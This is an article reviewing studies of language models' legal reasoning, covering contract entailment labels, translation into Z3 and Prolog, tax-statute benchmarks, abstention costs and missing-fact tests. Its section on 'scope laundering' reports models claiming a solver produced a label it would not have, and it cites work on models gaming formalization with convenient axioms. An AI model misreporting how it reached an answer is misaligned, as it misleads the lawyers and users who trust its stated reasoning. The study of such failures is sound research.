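P is true because it restricts only uses for which D is false. H is false because it requires F(a, j) whenever C(a) is true and S(j) is false. The clause therefore allows the customer to use the list to assess the joint venture, while the hypothesis forbids it. Since P is true and H is false, P ∧ ¬H is satisfiable and the clause does not entail H. If another clause forbade this use, F(a, j) would be true, and so would both P and H. The clause therefore does not contradict H either, so the label is neutral.

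The missing assumption is that the agreement states every purpose for which the supplier discloses confidential information:

- A: ∀x ∀p [(C(x) ∧ D(x, p)) → S(p)]

If x is confidential and the agreement does not state purpose p, then by A the supplier did not disclose x for p, so P forbids using x for p. P and A together therefore entail H. Wang and Gilpin want a solver to find additions like A automatically and submit them to a lawyer.

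One could reasonably object to the neutral label because the clause refers to whatever purpose the supplier disclosed the information for, and the agreement arguably "states" that purpose by describing it. S(p) would then be true whenever D(x, p) is, so A would follow from the meaning of the hypothesis and the original label would be correct even under the strict test. A solver cannot decide between these readings, because the person or model writing the formulas has already chosen one.

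### Labels that could have gone the other way

Other published labels are open to similar arguments. One premise requires the recipient to return all tangible information, including copies, and to confirm that it has destroyed everything it holds electronically. Wang and colleagues say that this contradicts the retention hypothesis. The conflict between the duty to return and the permission to retain depends on the rule that nobody may keep what they must return. Most people would grant this, but a solver treats MustReturn(x) and MayRetain(x) as unrelated until someone adds the rule as a formula:

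- ∀x ¬(MustReturn(x) ∧ MayRetain(x))

Even with this rule, the label is doubtful because the hypothesis is about *some* confidential information. What the recipient's staff remember from a meeting is neither tangible nor electronic, so the clause does not require them to give it up. So P ∧ H is satisfiable, and this example should be neutral by the same standard as the limited-use example.

The verbal-information hypothesis has the opposite problem. Under the premise, the parties' undertakings cover anything they disclose in any "way or form". Wang and colleagues label the hypothesis neutral because treating speech as one of those ways requires an assumption. But this assumption is about the ordinary meaning of "disclose", and most lawyers would make it without hesitation. If the customer's agreement had contained these words, nobody would have argued that the supplier's prices were unprotected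 because the supplier had given them orally. Annotators can't avoid relying on word meaning, and in another example they accepted without comment that "Recipient" in the clause and "Receiving Party" in the hypothesis are the same company.

The same example also shows a weakness of the minimal pairs. Wang and colleagues changed "verbally conveyed information" to "recorded information" and labeled the new hypothesis entailed. They describe such changes as supplying the missing assumption, but this one substitutes a different claim. A model could get both versions right just by matching the word "recorded" to the clause. A cleaner experiment would keep the hypothesis unchanged and add a sentence to the premise, such as "Speaking is a way of disclosing information." Any change in the model's answer from neutral to entailed would then have to come from the added sentence.

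One of the annotation guideline's own examples is disputable. It says that permission to disclose information to affiliates does not entail permission to disclose information, because the second statement drops the restriction. This is right if "may disclose" means "may disclose to anyone", but the entailment holds if it means "may disclose to someone".

Correcting these labels would move some examples into neutral and others out of it, so the effect on the total of 71 is hard to predict. In an abstract for the same conference, Wang and colleagues say the main difficulty is the lack of a clear boundary between a valid inference and an unjustified assumption, and their own labels support this view.

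### From clause to solver

*Autoformalization* means using a language model to translate ordinary text into formal logic or code. Wang and colleagues divided it into four instructions:

1. Pick out the clauses that are relevant to the hypothesis.
2. Give equivalent expressions the same name. If "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" become different symbols, the solver will find no connection between them and return neutral.
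3. Translate the premise and the hypothesis into first-order logic, and write down assumptions from the contract's legal context as separate formulas.
4. Avoid degenerate solutions, such as a world with no confidential information. Every statement of the form "all confidential information is…" is true in such a world, because nothing could make it false.

The model then writes a Python program for Z3, an *SMT solver*, which decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. Z3 first checks the premise, which the strict test assumes to be consistent, and then determines the label by testing whether P ∧ ¬H and P ∧ H are satisfiable. When a program failed to run, the researchers sent the model the error message and asked for a correction up to three times before marking the program invalid.

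The third instruction conflicts with the labels because it told the models to write down legal knowledge, which the annotators had been told not to add. Wang and colleagues give the example of a clause that requires either party to return materials on request. The model's translation included formulas about permissions and about obligations that survive the agreement, neither of which appears in the clause. They correctly call these additions ungrounded, but the model had been prompted to supply something of the kind. A human reviewer can strike out unjustified additions when they are written as separate formulas, but here the solver accepted them all.

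### Accuracy and the direction of error

Each model labeled the examples using four methods. The *simple prompt* was the annotators' guideline. The *structured prompt* contained the instructions for formal reasoning but asked directly for a label. In *model as solver*, the model translated the example into logic and then gave the label itself. In the last method, Z3 determined the label from the model's translation. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the strict labels.

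| Model | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Model as solver | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy. Compared with the simple prompt, acting as the solver raised accuracy for three of the five models. Claude improved by about 20 points, Qwen by 4.0 and Llama by 2.7, while GPT-OSS lost 0.7 and DeepSeek lost 4.2. With roughly 600 examples, differences of about four points could be due to chance, so only Claude's improvement is clear. Claude was also the best at writing Z3 code.

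The conclusion holds for all five models only if the structured prompt is the baseline, and that prompt made every model worse. A likely reason is that it tells the model to supply assumptions. The next table shows how often each method labelled a neutral example as entailed (over-entailment) and how often it labelled an entailed example as neutral, both as percentages of all examples.

| Model | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Model as solver | Z3 |
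|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.3 / 2.5 | 28.9 / 0.4 | 8.9 / 6.5 | 3.9 / 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 / 9.8 | 23.7 / 2.4 | 2.9 / 26.2 | 1.1 / 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 17.4 / 6.5 | 20.4 / 5.2 | 7.4 / 17.9 | 8.2 / 18.1 |
| Qwen | 25.9 / 1.3 | 26.2 / 1.1 | 15.4 / 9.6 | 12.6 / 14.9 |
| Llama | 30.4 / 4.2 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 18.8 / 6.7 | 11.3 / 27.3 |

The simple prompt provides the best evidence of over-entailment, because it told the models not to assume anything beyond the premise and all five still did. Neutral examples made up 48% of the set, so Llama's over-entailment rate of 30.4% across the whole set means it labelled about 63% of the neutral examples as entailed. DeepSeek mislabelled about 25% of them this way, and the other three models fell in between. The structured prompt increased over-entailment in every model, though only barely for Qwen.

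Once logic is involved, the table doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that over-entailment was the dominant error across all models and methods. As its own solver, DeepSeek wrongly labeled 26.2% of the examples neutral when they were entailed and another 14.1% neutral when they were contradicted, but only 2.9% of its labels erred toward over-entailment. GPT-OSS also erred mostly toward neutral, as did Z3 with every model's translations. Mix-ups between entailment and contradiction never exceeded 2.5%.

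Z3's low scores are partly due to invalid programs, which counted as wrong answers. After three attempts at repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs were still invalid, as were 23.6% of DeepSeek's, 15.6% of Qwen's and 6.1% of GPT-OSS's. DeepSeek's accuracy was about 59% among the programs that ran, compared with 45.3% overall, but this was still lower than its score with the simple prompt. Because the invalid programs never reached the solver, they can't be used to judge whether strict reasoning is too cautious.

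Some of the figures are also inconsistent. DeepSeek's errors as its own solver add up to 45.4%, but an accuracy of 64.2% allows at most 35.8%. For Z3 with Claude's translations, Wang and colleagues report a 25.5% error rate and no invalid programs, but the individual errors add up to only 12.0%. If that list of errors is complete, Z3's accuracy was 88.0%, and the solver did better than Claude rather than worse.

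If the published 83.0% and 74.5% are right, the higher accuracy means better source faithfulness, apart from the disputable cases, because the strict labels penalize unverified assumptions. A model that imitated a typical reader would have repeated the original labels and been wrong on the 109 that changed. Wang and colleagues explain such gaps as a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, in which LLMs score higher because they rely on unverified assumptions. That trade-off might still exist for reasoning faithfulness, because Claude could have reached the right label by reading the clause, without using the formulas it had just written.

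### Scope laundering and two other failures

*Scope laundering* is the study's term for a model reporting a label as the solver's result when the solver, run on the same formulas, returns a different one. With the limited-use clause, for example, a model might write P and H exactly as above and then report that the solver found entailment, although Z3 would find the joint-venture situation and return neutral. The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid inputs are excluded.

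How alarming this is depends on whether the models could run code. Wang and colleagues' prompt asked the model to classify the example "by running the solver", but they describe no tool for running code. If the model had none, every label in this condition came from its own judgment, including the ones that matched Z3, and the experimental setup prevented it from executing the code. An honest model should have said that it could not run Z3, but the prompt required one of three labels, which left little room for saying so. A better test would provide a working solver and check the log for calls to it.

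The model's label can be right even when there is a mismatch. Z3 returns neutral whenever the translation omits a connection that the clause makes, for instance because the model used two names for one party. If the model then answers "entailed", its answer is correct for the clause even though its formulas don't support it. The published accuracies imply that Claude was right and Z3 wrong on at least 8.5% of the examples. The study does not separate mismatches in which the model was right from those in which it invented support. The rates are also hard to compare because their base is unclear. Only 15.6% of Qwen's programs were invalid, which is too few to explain the drop from 52.5% to 28.6% if both are percentages of the whole set.

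The mismatches show that a model's formulas can be a poor guide to its answer. A lawyer who sees a page of logic followed by "entailed" will assume that the conclusion was derived from that logic, but in a substantial share of cases it could not have been.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* examined a related risk outside law, that a model might choose convenient axioms to make a proof succeed. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Between 87% and 99% of the proofs compiled, and the researchers found no systematic gaming when the models wrote axioms and proof together. Those models had to produce a proof that a checker would accept, whereas the contract models could give any label. This may explain why the paper found less cause for concern than the contract test did, but so may differences in the tasks or models.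 *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of this kind of translation, warns that comparisons between papers are unreliable because there is no standard way to evaluate the translations.

The second failure, *implicit constraint blindness*, occurs when Z3 correctly finds entailment or contradiction and the model misses it. Wang and colleagues attribute it to general rules hidden in statements about existence. For example, "There is no permitted use outside the project" forbids every such use without containing the word "every". The rates were low, from 0.7% for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude. A case counts only if Z3 gets it right, and Claude's translations gave Z3 the most correct answers, so Claude's higher rate does not mean it is the worst at interpreting formulas.

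*Program synthesis failure* means writing code that does not work. Many of the errors were *sort mismatches*, in which a program supplies the wrong type of object, such as a purpose where a predicate expects a piece of information. Llama often mixed Python with SMT-LIB, the solver's input language. The text gives Claude's rate of faulty code as 25.5%, but a table gives the same figure for Claude's wrong classifications, so one of the two may be a mistake. All of Claude's programs eventually ran. Wang and colleagues also mention correcting some outputs by hand, so the percentages of invalid outputs may understate how much help the models needed.

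### Tests on newer models

The five models were behind the leading systems by late 2026, and Llama 3.1 8B was small even when it came out in 2024. The model labeled "ChatGPT" in one table is GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, not the model behind the ChatGPT service at the time. Nobody seems to have repeated the strict-label experiment on newer models.

The closest recent work, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses the original ContractNLI labels. It tested ten systems on whole agreements, asking each system about each of 30 selected hypotheses twelve times while varying the rest of the request. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 86.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.3% and GPT-6 Astra 76.4%. Astra gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on six of the 30 hypotheses, and Sonnet did so on one.

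These persistent errors could be over-entailment or the reverse. The strict labels match the original ones on 391 of the 500 relabeled examples, so a perfect strict reasoner would score about 78% on the original labels of that set. A model can therefore lose points on ContractNLI for not going beyond the text. Telling the two kinds of error apart would require applying the strict test to the disputed answers.

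Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays much the same. When the request also showed other hypotheses, Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of its 90 answers, for a net gain of one correct answer. This is another reason not to give much weight to the small differences between prompts in the strict-label study.

Two other projects alter the contracts themselves. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite benchmark examples to make them harder without changing the correct answer. The accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models on ContractNLI fell by 15.6% on average. Human participants checked whether the answers were still correct after rewriting for two other benchmarks, but not for the contracts. The check is especially difficult for contracts because a small change of wording can preserve an entailment for a typical reader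 but break it under the strict test.

Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, planted flaws in contracts, including ContractNLI agreements, and asked models to detect them. When the flaw was an inconsistency between two passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 98.5% of the altered ContractNLI agreements, but only 32.8% of its warnings were correct. Flagging nearly everything is a different mistake from over-entailment, but both involve claiming more than the text supports.

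None of these tests gives credit for recognizing that a contract leaves a question open and saying what is missing. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of questions about leases, comes closer because it evaluates whether the system should have answered at all, as well as the conclusion and the evidence for it.

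## Statute tasks in which the rule is given and facts may be missing

In the contract tests, a model reads a clause and decides what follows from it. A statute task gives the model a rule and the facts of a case and asks how the rule applies. The premise is the rule and the facts together, and an assumption can enter through either. If the facts do not mention one of the rule's conditions, somebody has to decide whether to treat that condition as unmet or unknown. Test designers have usually decided this in advance, often without telling the model.

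### The SARA tax cases

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, built the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA) from nine sections of the US tax code. They simplified the sections so that none refers to a rule outside the set. For each subsection they wrote one short case where it applies and one where it does not, for a total of 276 yes/no cases. In another 100 cases, the task is to calculate how much tax somebody owes.

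A hand-written translation of every rule and case into Prolog gets all 376 cases right. Prolog is a programming language that answers a query by searching for a proof from stated facts and rules. The language models of 2020 scored about 50% on the yes/no cases, no better than guessing, and did about as well without the statute as with it.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, reproduce a case about section 7703(a)(2), under which a person legally separated from a spouse by a divorce decree does not count as married. Alice and Bob married on April 5, 2012, and a decree separated them on September 16, 2017. The hypothesis is that the provision applies to Alice for 2012. In outline, the program reaches its answer like this:

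1. The facts become a marriage, with Alice and Bob as its parties and a start date, and a legal separation with its own date.
2. The rule tests whether a decree had separated the person from a spouse by the end of the tax year.
3. For 2012, Prolog looks for a decree dated December 31, 2012 or earlier. It finds only the one from 2017, so the query fails and the label is "contradiction".

The same query would succeed for 2017. Even the 2012 answer relies on the assumption, not stated in the case, that the couple had no earlier decree.

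### When the file does not mention a divorce

Suppose the file records only the wedding. Does Alice count as married for 2017? Leaving aside a spouse's death and some special cases, she does if the wedding took place and no decree had separated the couple by the end of the year. Let W stand for the wedding, S for the separation and M for being married:

- M ↔ (W ∧ ¬S)

The file establishes W but does not mention S. Prolog evaluates ¬S by *negation as failure*, searching for a proof of S and treating ¬S as true if the search fails. M follows, so Alice is married. This applies the same closed-world assumption that kept Harry a British subject until somebody recorded a disqualifying fact. In an SMT solver, S can be true or false unless a formula fixes its value. M and ¬M are therefore both consistent with the file, and the label is neutral.

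| What the file contains about a decree | Prolog | SMT solver |
|---|---|---|
| A decree from 2017 | Not married | Not married |
| A statement that there was no decree | Married | Married |
| Nothing | Married | Open |

Prolog facts are positive statements, so the second and third files look the same after translation. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) tell models translating SARA cases to write nothing when a taxpayer "takes the standard deduction", because the program already treats that deduction as the default.

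An engineer can get either reading from either program, by adding ¬S to the solver's formulas or by writing Prolog rules that track what is unknown. The first reading assumes that the file mentions every decree. That is reasonable for SARA, whose creators wrote the cases and can vouch that they left nothing out. They also disclose the related assumption that an event with no recorded end is still going on, which they treat as common sense that the statutes leave undefined. A person who asks a chatbot a tax question has not vouched that the facts are complete.

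Assuming that unstated facts are false can help or hurt the same person. Alice counts as married if the facts don't mention a separation decree, because separation is an exception to the rule, but she would count as single if they didn't mention the wedding, because the wedding is a condition.

Test instructions can also conflict with the labels. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tell models not to assume any unstated facts, and define a contradiction as a claim that cannot be true, but they accept only "entailment" or "contradiction" as an answer. Under those instructions, the question about Alice in 2017 has no correct answer. Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine tests of rule-following in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*. In ShARC, a dataset that lets a model ask for more information, they found two records with identical inputs but different official answers, "No" for one and a clarifying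 question for the other.

The problem is less visible when the answer is an amount. An SMT solver returns one value that satisfies the formulas, even if others would too. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested a system on 96 of SARA's tax calculations, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues describe the system as using such a solver. Unless the system also checks that no other amount is possible, its answer may depend on a value the solver assigned to a missing fact.

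### Reading the statute or remembering it

The US tax code is widely available online, so a model can answer a SARA question from memory. In 2023 Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, which was then OpenAI's leading text model, by running each prompt with and without the statute. The best prompt scored 71% on 100 yes/no cases with the statute and 38% without it. A prompt with ten worked examples scored 57% either way.

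GPT-3 had partial knowledge of the U.S. Code. It correctly identified eight of the nine SARA sections from their text, but in 530 attempts to recite a section of federal law it never produced the exact wording. When asked about section 152(d)(2)(A) without the text, it described a provision on brothers and sisters, but the section actually covers children and their descendants.

To rule out memorization, the researchers generated statutes from made-up words. One statute defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines "soultratessly", and subsection (c) defines "parkinse", which includes any "portle". Alexis is a portle, so subsection (c) applies, but GPT-3 answered that subsection (b) did. It was right 78% of the time on statutes this simple. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored 100% on the simplest statutes and 81% on the most complex.

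Of GPT-3's 2,272 errors on made-up words, 2,204 came from applying a provision that did not apply. Accuracy also fell to 54% when the question was whether (b) applied to Alexis, "making her a rolang". Alexis is a rolang, but under (c), so the question pairs a true conclusion with the wrong authority, as a misgrounded citation does.

Even the invented statutes rely on a closed-world assumption, which treats anything not stated as false. Nothing in the text prevents a portle from also being something that (b) covers, so strictly the text neither establishes nor rules out that (b) applies. GPT-3's "yes" was therefore wrong, but the official "no" also goes beyond the text.

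Kordjamshidi and colleagues updated the experiment by altering amounts and dates in SARA's statutes, varying the amounts in its cases by up to 30%, and recomputing the answers. On yes/no questions that involve arithmetic, GPT-5 scored 98% on the originals, 85% with altered statutes, and 73% with altered statutes and cases. When GPT-5 only translated the case into Prolog and a hand-coded version of the statute produced the answer, it scored 95% on all three versions.

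They attribute much of the fall to models having seen SARA in training. In a quiz on picking out the dataset's original wording from close paraphrases, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90% after an adjustment for chance. Memory plausibly explains some of the fall, but probably not all of it. The false claims in the cases with altered amounts misstate the tax by only 1% to 5%, so a small arithmetic error can produce the wrong answer. On questions that asked for the amount itself, GPT-5's score fell only from 80% to 74%.

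The steady Prolog scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the altered statute already coded and the model never had to apply the new figures. On yes/no questions without arithmetic, GPT-5 did better answering directly (90%) than through Prolog (81%).

### What a refusal is worth

A wrong tax return costs money, and so does paying a professional. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, put a price on both. They gave models SARA's 100 tax calculations and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the official amount to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

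- *Direct:* the model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax.
- *Parsed:* the model translates the relevant rules and the facts into a Prolog program, which calculates the tax. If the program fails or runs for more than ten seconds, the system declines to answer.
- *Few-shot:* the model translates only the facts. It receives the hand-coded statutes and five similar cases with their correct translations.

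In some runs the system answered only if two attempts agreed. If y is the true tax and ŷ the system's answer, each case costs:

- ŷ − y, if the answer is too high
- 0.2 × (y − ŷ), if it is too low by more than $5,000 or 10% of y, whichever is larger (the federal penalty for a substantial understatement)
- $270, if the system declines (the average American's cost of filing)
- nothing otherwise.

A company that charged the average over the 100 cases would break even after paying for its own errors. The last column below shows how much of that average comes from refusals, at $2.70 each.

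| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Cost per case | From refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 | $270.00 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 | $0 |
| o3, parsed | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 | $27.00 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 | $0 |
| GPT-5, parsed | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 | $91.80 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 | $13.50 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot, two runs agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 | $37.80 |
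| GPT-5, few-shot | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 | $13.50 |

When GPT-5 answered directly, it got 76 cases right but cost more than a system that never answers. With Prolog, it got only 53 right but cost less than half as much because it declined 34 cases. Requiring two runs of GPT-4.1 to agree added $24.30 in refusal costs but cut the cost of errors from about $234 to about $2.

The size of the errors matters as much as their number. If a wrong answer costs L on average and has probability p, declining is cheaper when pL exceeds $270. GPT-5's direct errors cost about $1,250 each, so a case should go to a professional once the chance of error exceeds roughly 22%. For o3, whose direct errors averaged about $14,600, the threshold is below 2%. These averages depend on a few very large mistakes, and the 90% interval for GPT-4.1's $247.99 is plus or minus $342. The formula also assigns no cost to answers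 that are slightly too low.

The system declines to answer when a program crashes or two answers differ, but neither check tests for missing facts. If the file omits Alice's divorce, the program will still run and treat her as married, and a second run will probably give the same answer. SARA cannot be used to measure this failure because its cases are complete by design.

Jurayj and colleagues value Prolog partly because an auditor can inspect the program that produced the answer. Inspection is necessary because a faulty program can still produce the correct answer. Xiao and Cai describe an example from DeonticBench, a later dataset that reuses SARA. A taxpayer named Alice has her father Bob as a dependent, and the statute grants $2,000 for each of them. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves out Alice, but still produces the correct total of $4,000.

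### Yes or no on the Japanese bar exam

COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing, uses questions from the Japanese bar exam. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on Article 9 of the Civil Code, which makes legal acts by an adult under guardianship voidable, except for buying daily necessities and other everyday acts. The hypothesis is that if such a person buys daily necessities without the guardian's consent, the guardian may cancel the contract. The official answer is no.

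An exam candidate would agree at once, though Article 9 removes only one ground for cancelling. If the seller had committed fraud, another article could provide a different ground. The candidate assumes there was no fraud because the question does not mention any.

Suppose the person bought a bicycle. Whether that is an everyday purchase depends on how the person lives, and neither the article nor the question settles it. In the task's formal definition, "yes" means that the articles entail the hypothesis and "no" means that they entail its negation. Here they entail neither, so the dataset's compilers must drop the question or give it a label that doesn't fit. If they label such questions "no", that label covers both cases where the law rules the hypothesis out and cases where the law given does not establish it, and a client would act differently on each.

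High scores therefore do not show that a model can tell when a statute leaves a question open. Qwen3-32B, a model anyone can download, answered 92% of the 82 questions from 2025 correctly. When Nguyen and colleagues had copies of a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, debate each question until they agreed, its accuracy on the same questions rose from 86% to 95%. The copies could argue for yes or no, but they could not answer that the text does not settle the question.

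### Removing a fact the rule needs

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang et al., 2026) reports the most informative test of missing facts. The team worked with Colorado's labor department, which gave them its training guide for officials who decide unemployment claims. They used the guide to write 250 questions and withheld one to four necessary facts from 56% of them, making "inconclusive" the correct answer to those questions.

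In one of their examples, an employer permanently cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quit within a week. The local rate for the job was $32 to $38. These facts seem to support the claim, but the guide also requires that the worker objected to the cut, and the file doesn't show whether the worker did. It also doesn't show whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, which is another question in the guide.

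The researchers gave each system the same statutes and guidance, first with an ordinary prompt and then with instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical facts were missing. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| System | Complete files, ordinary prompt | Incomplete files, ordinary prompt | Complete files, told to defer | Incomplete files, told to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
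| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | – | – |

The 15% average on incomplete files under the ordinary prompt overstates the problem somewhat, because that prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention the option of deferring. Even with instructions, Sonnet decided more than half of the cases it should have left open, which is harder to attribute to the prompt's wording.

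GPT 5.2 overcorrected and began to withhold decisions on complete files. On these figures, the instructions raise its overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of files are incomplete. Afane and colleagues' system, SPEC, lists the legal requirements and checks each against the file before deciding. It scored 89% on both complete and incomplete files, although its checklist came from the same guide that defined the missing facts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on them.

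With the ordinary prompt, Sonnet denied 94 of the 139 incomplete claims, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The pattern resembles negation as failure, as if Sonnet treated unproved eligibility as ineligibility. SPEC's instructions forbid inferring from silence that something did not happen. But the prompt that instructed models to defer also instructed them to assume that every claimant was available for work unless the file indicated otherwise. This assumption is also a default, but it is written in the prompt, so readers can see it and object.

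A missing rule can be as misleading as a missing fact. Xiao and Cai found a yes/no question in *LegalBench*'s version of SARA about a head of household with a taxable income of $97,407. The tax is $17,544 plus 31% of the income above $76,400, or $24,056, but the excerpt supplied to the model omits the rates. A model can confirm the figure only by recalling the rates or guessing, so the benchmark gives credit for an answer that the supplied text does not support. *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test on Korean law, includes a set of 279 questions, 230 of which deliberately supply insufficient statutes and require the model to choose the missing one.

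Two other designs test missing facts more directly. *PROSE* (2026) deletes the facts that support one element of a criminal charge without adding anything in the defendant's favor, so the correct label becomes "not established". *Thomson* (2026) scores models on whether they identify what is missing. One of its questions describes a goat that injured two farmhands but omits who owned the goat and which state's law applies.

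*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a finding from outside law that models silently filled in omitted details 41.1% of the time on a set of incomplete prompts. Some of those guesses may have been sensible, and even people with legal training find it difficult to grade assumptions. In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*, Kang, Qu and colleagues (2023) let law students fill gaps with reasonable defaults, such as assuming that a twenty-year-old of unknown marital status is single. The students then graded ChatGPT's analyses, including its assumptions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 without the questions about assumptions and 0.55 with them.

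## Predicting terms removed from real contracts

Under the strict test, a model that supplies a missing contract term makes an error even if its guess is right. To measure how often such guesses are right, Arbel and Hoffman hid one clause in each of a set of real signed contracts and asked people and language models to predict what it provided. The models chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers. This is good evidence that an inference beyond the text can be accurate, but weaker evidence about what a court should do when the parties never wrote the term.

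### A truckload of bottles

In one of the three contracts, Milo's Tea Company agreed to buy all the containers it needed of certain types from CKS Packaging, which makes plastic bottles. The researchers invented a dispute in which Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra 20-ounce bottles, a full truckload, for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for several months. Milo's then says it doesn't need them and refuses to take them.

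Participants read the contract without its inventory clause. They had to say whether, under the hidden clause, CKS could make Milo's pay, and they chose from four answers in random order:

- No, the parties did not agree to use forecasts for planning inventory.
- No, the parties allowed for payment only on signed purchase orders.
- Yes, because Milo's gave a projection and CKS relied on it.
- Yes, because CKS has held the bottles for a long time.

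The hidden clause covers stock that CKS holds for Milo's "as a result of a purchase order or forecast". If the stock becomes obsolete, stays in storage for more than three months or is left over when the contract ends, CKS may deliver it and invoice Milo's. The official answer is therefore that Milo's must pay because of its projection.

Participants who answered the payment question correctly also had to predict the price. The clause lets CKS charge either current prices ($8,950) or the cost of raw materials and storage ($6,400). The models answered the payment question correctly in 84 of 120 runs, but got the price wrong in all 84. In 81 of those runs, they chose $8,516, the price listed in the contract's first section. Anyone who saw only the payment answers would have thought the models had worked out the clause.

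Hiding a real clause is meant to provide a known answer to grade against, but someone still has to interpret the clause to decide which option it supports, and here that is debatable. CKS can send an invoice only if it made the bottles because of an order or forecast *and* a second condition is met, such as three months in storage. The projection answer gives the first condition and the storage answer gives the second. Arbel and Hoffman admit that the storage answer is tempting, but prefer the projection because it caused CKS to make the bottles. That reading is reasonable, though a participant who chose storage also predicted part of the clause.

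### Scores for people and models

In the second scenario, a talent agency claims its commission after an injured musician cancels a show. In the third, a law firm claims its percentage after a client settles without telling the firm. All three contracts came from PACER, the paywalled database of US federal court records, so they were less likely to be in the models' training data. The researchers found only the bottle contract in a free archive, and the models did worst on that one, so memorization probably doesn't explain their success.

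| Group | Sample | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | 465, from an online survey platform | 55% |
| Law students | 77 | Slightly above lay readers |
| Lawyers and judges | 48, with a median of 18.5 years in practice | 59% |
| Models | 6, with 20 runs each | 88% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GLM 5.1 scored 70%. On the stricter measure of getting both questions right, people scored about 26% and the models 54%.

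The differences between the human groups were not statistically significant, and each score averages only three disputes. Lay readers got 71% on the law firm's fee but 32% on the musician. The models got 70% on the bottles, so they must have averaged about 97% on the other two. Some of the models' lead may also reflect effort, since the lay readers worked through long contracts for about $12 an hour.

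Lawyers did worse than lay readers on the question about the bottles. Most of those who got it wrong thought Milo's had to pay only for signed purchase orders, which is a sensible guess about what such a contract would say.

### Reading the contract or knowing the type of deal

A model could predict a hidden term from the rest of the contract or from knowing what similar contracts usually say. To separate the two, the researchers gave the models only the contract's title and the question. Accuracy fell to 68%, which was 43 points above chance, compared with 63 points above chance when the models had the contract. This fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract.

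Without the contract, accuracy fell almost to chance in the musician scenario but did not fall in the scenarios about the bottles and the law firm's fee. The evidence from this check that the models used the text therefore comes from the musician's contract, which had this sentence in a visible section: "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." That sentence leaves open the amount of the commission and any exception for the agency's own negligence, but it makes both "no" answers hard to defend, so a strict reader could have come close to the answer without predicting the removed term.

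The result for the bottles is harder to explain. Arbel and Hoffman attribute the lawyers' mistakes to a deal that departed from commercial norms, but they suggest that the models succeeded without the contract because the deal matched those norms. The description of the dispute may instead have been enough for the models to succeed, since a buyer who asks for a truckload of bottles and then refuses to take them sounds like the party who should pay.

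In another check, the researchers rewrote each contract to favor the other side and kept the questions the same. The models' accuracy was 60%. The researchers don't say whether the original or the reversed answer counted as correct, but they later use the figure as an estimate for deals "written against the grain", which implies that the reversed answer did. If so, the models missed the change 40% of the time.

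To check whether the models were exploiting the multiple-choice format, the researchers also wrote yes-or-no questions about 145 other agreements. The models could often name the winner from the description of the dispute alone. For each model, the researchers then selected the disputes that the other models had mostly got wrong without the contract. On these, adding the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, still just below the 50% expected from random guessing.

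### Ordinary and unusual terms

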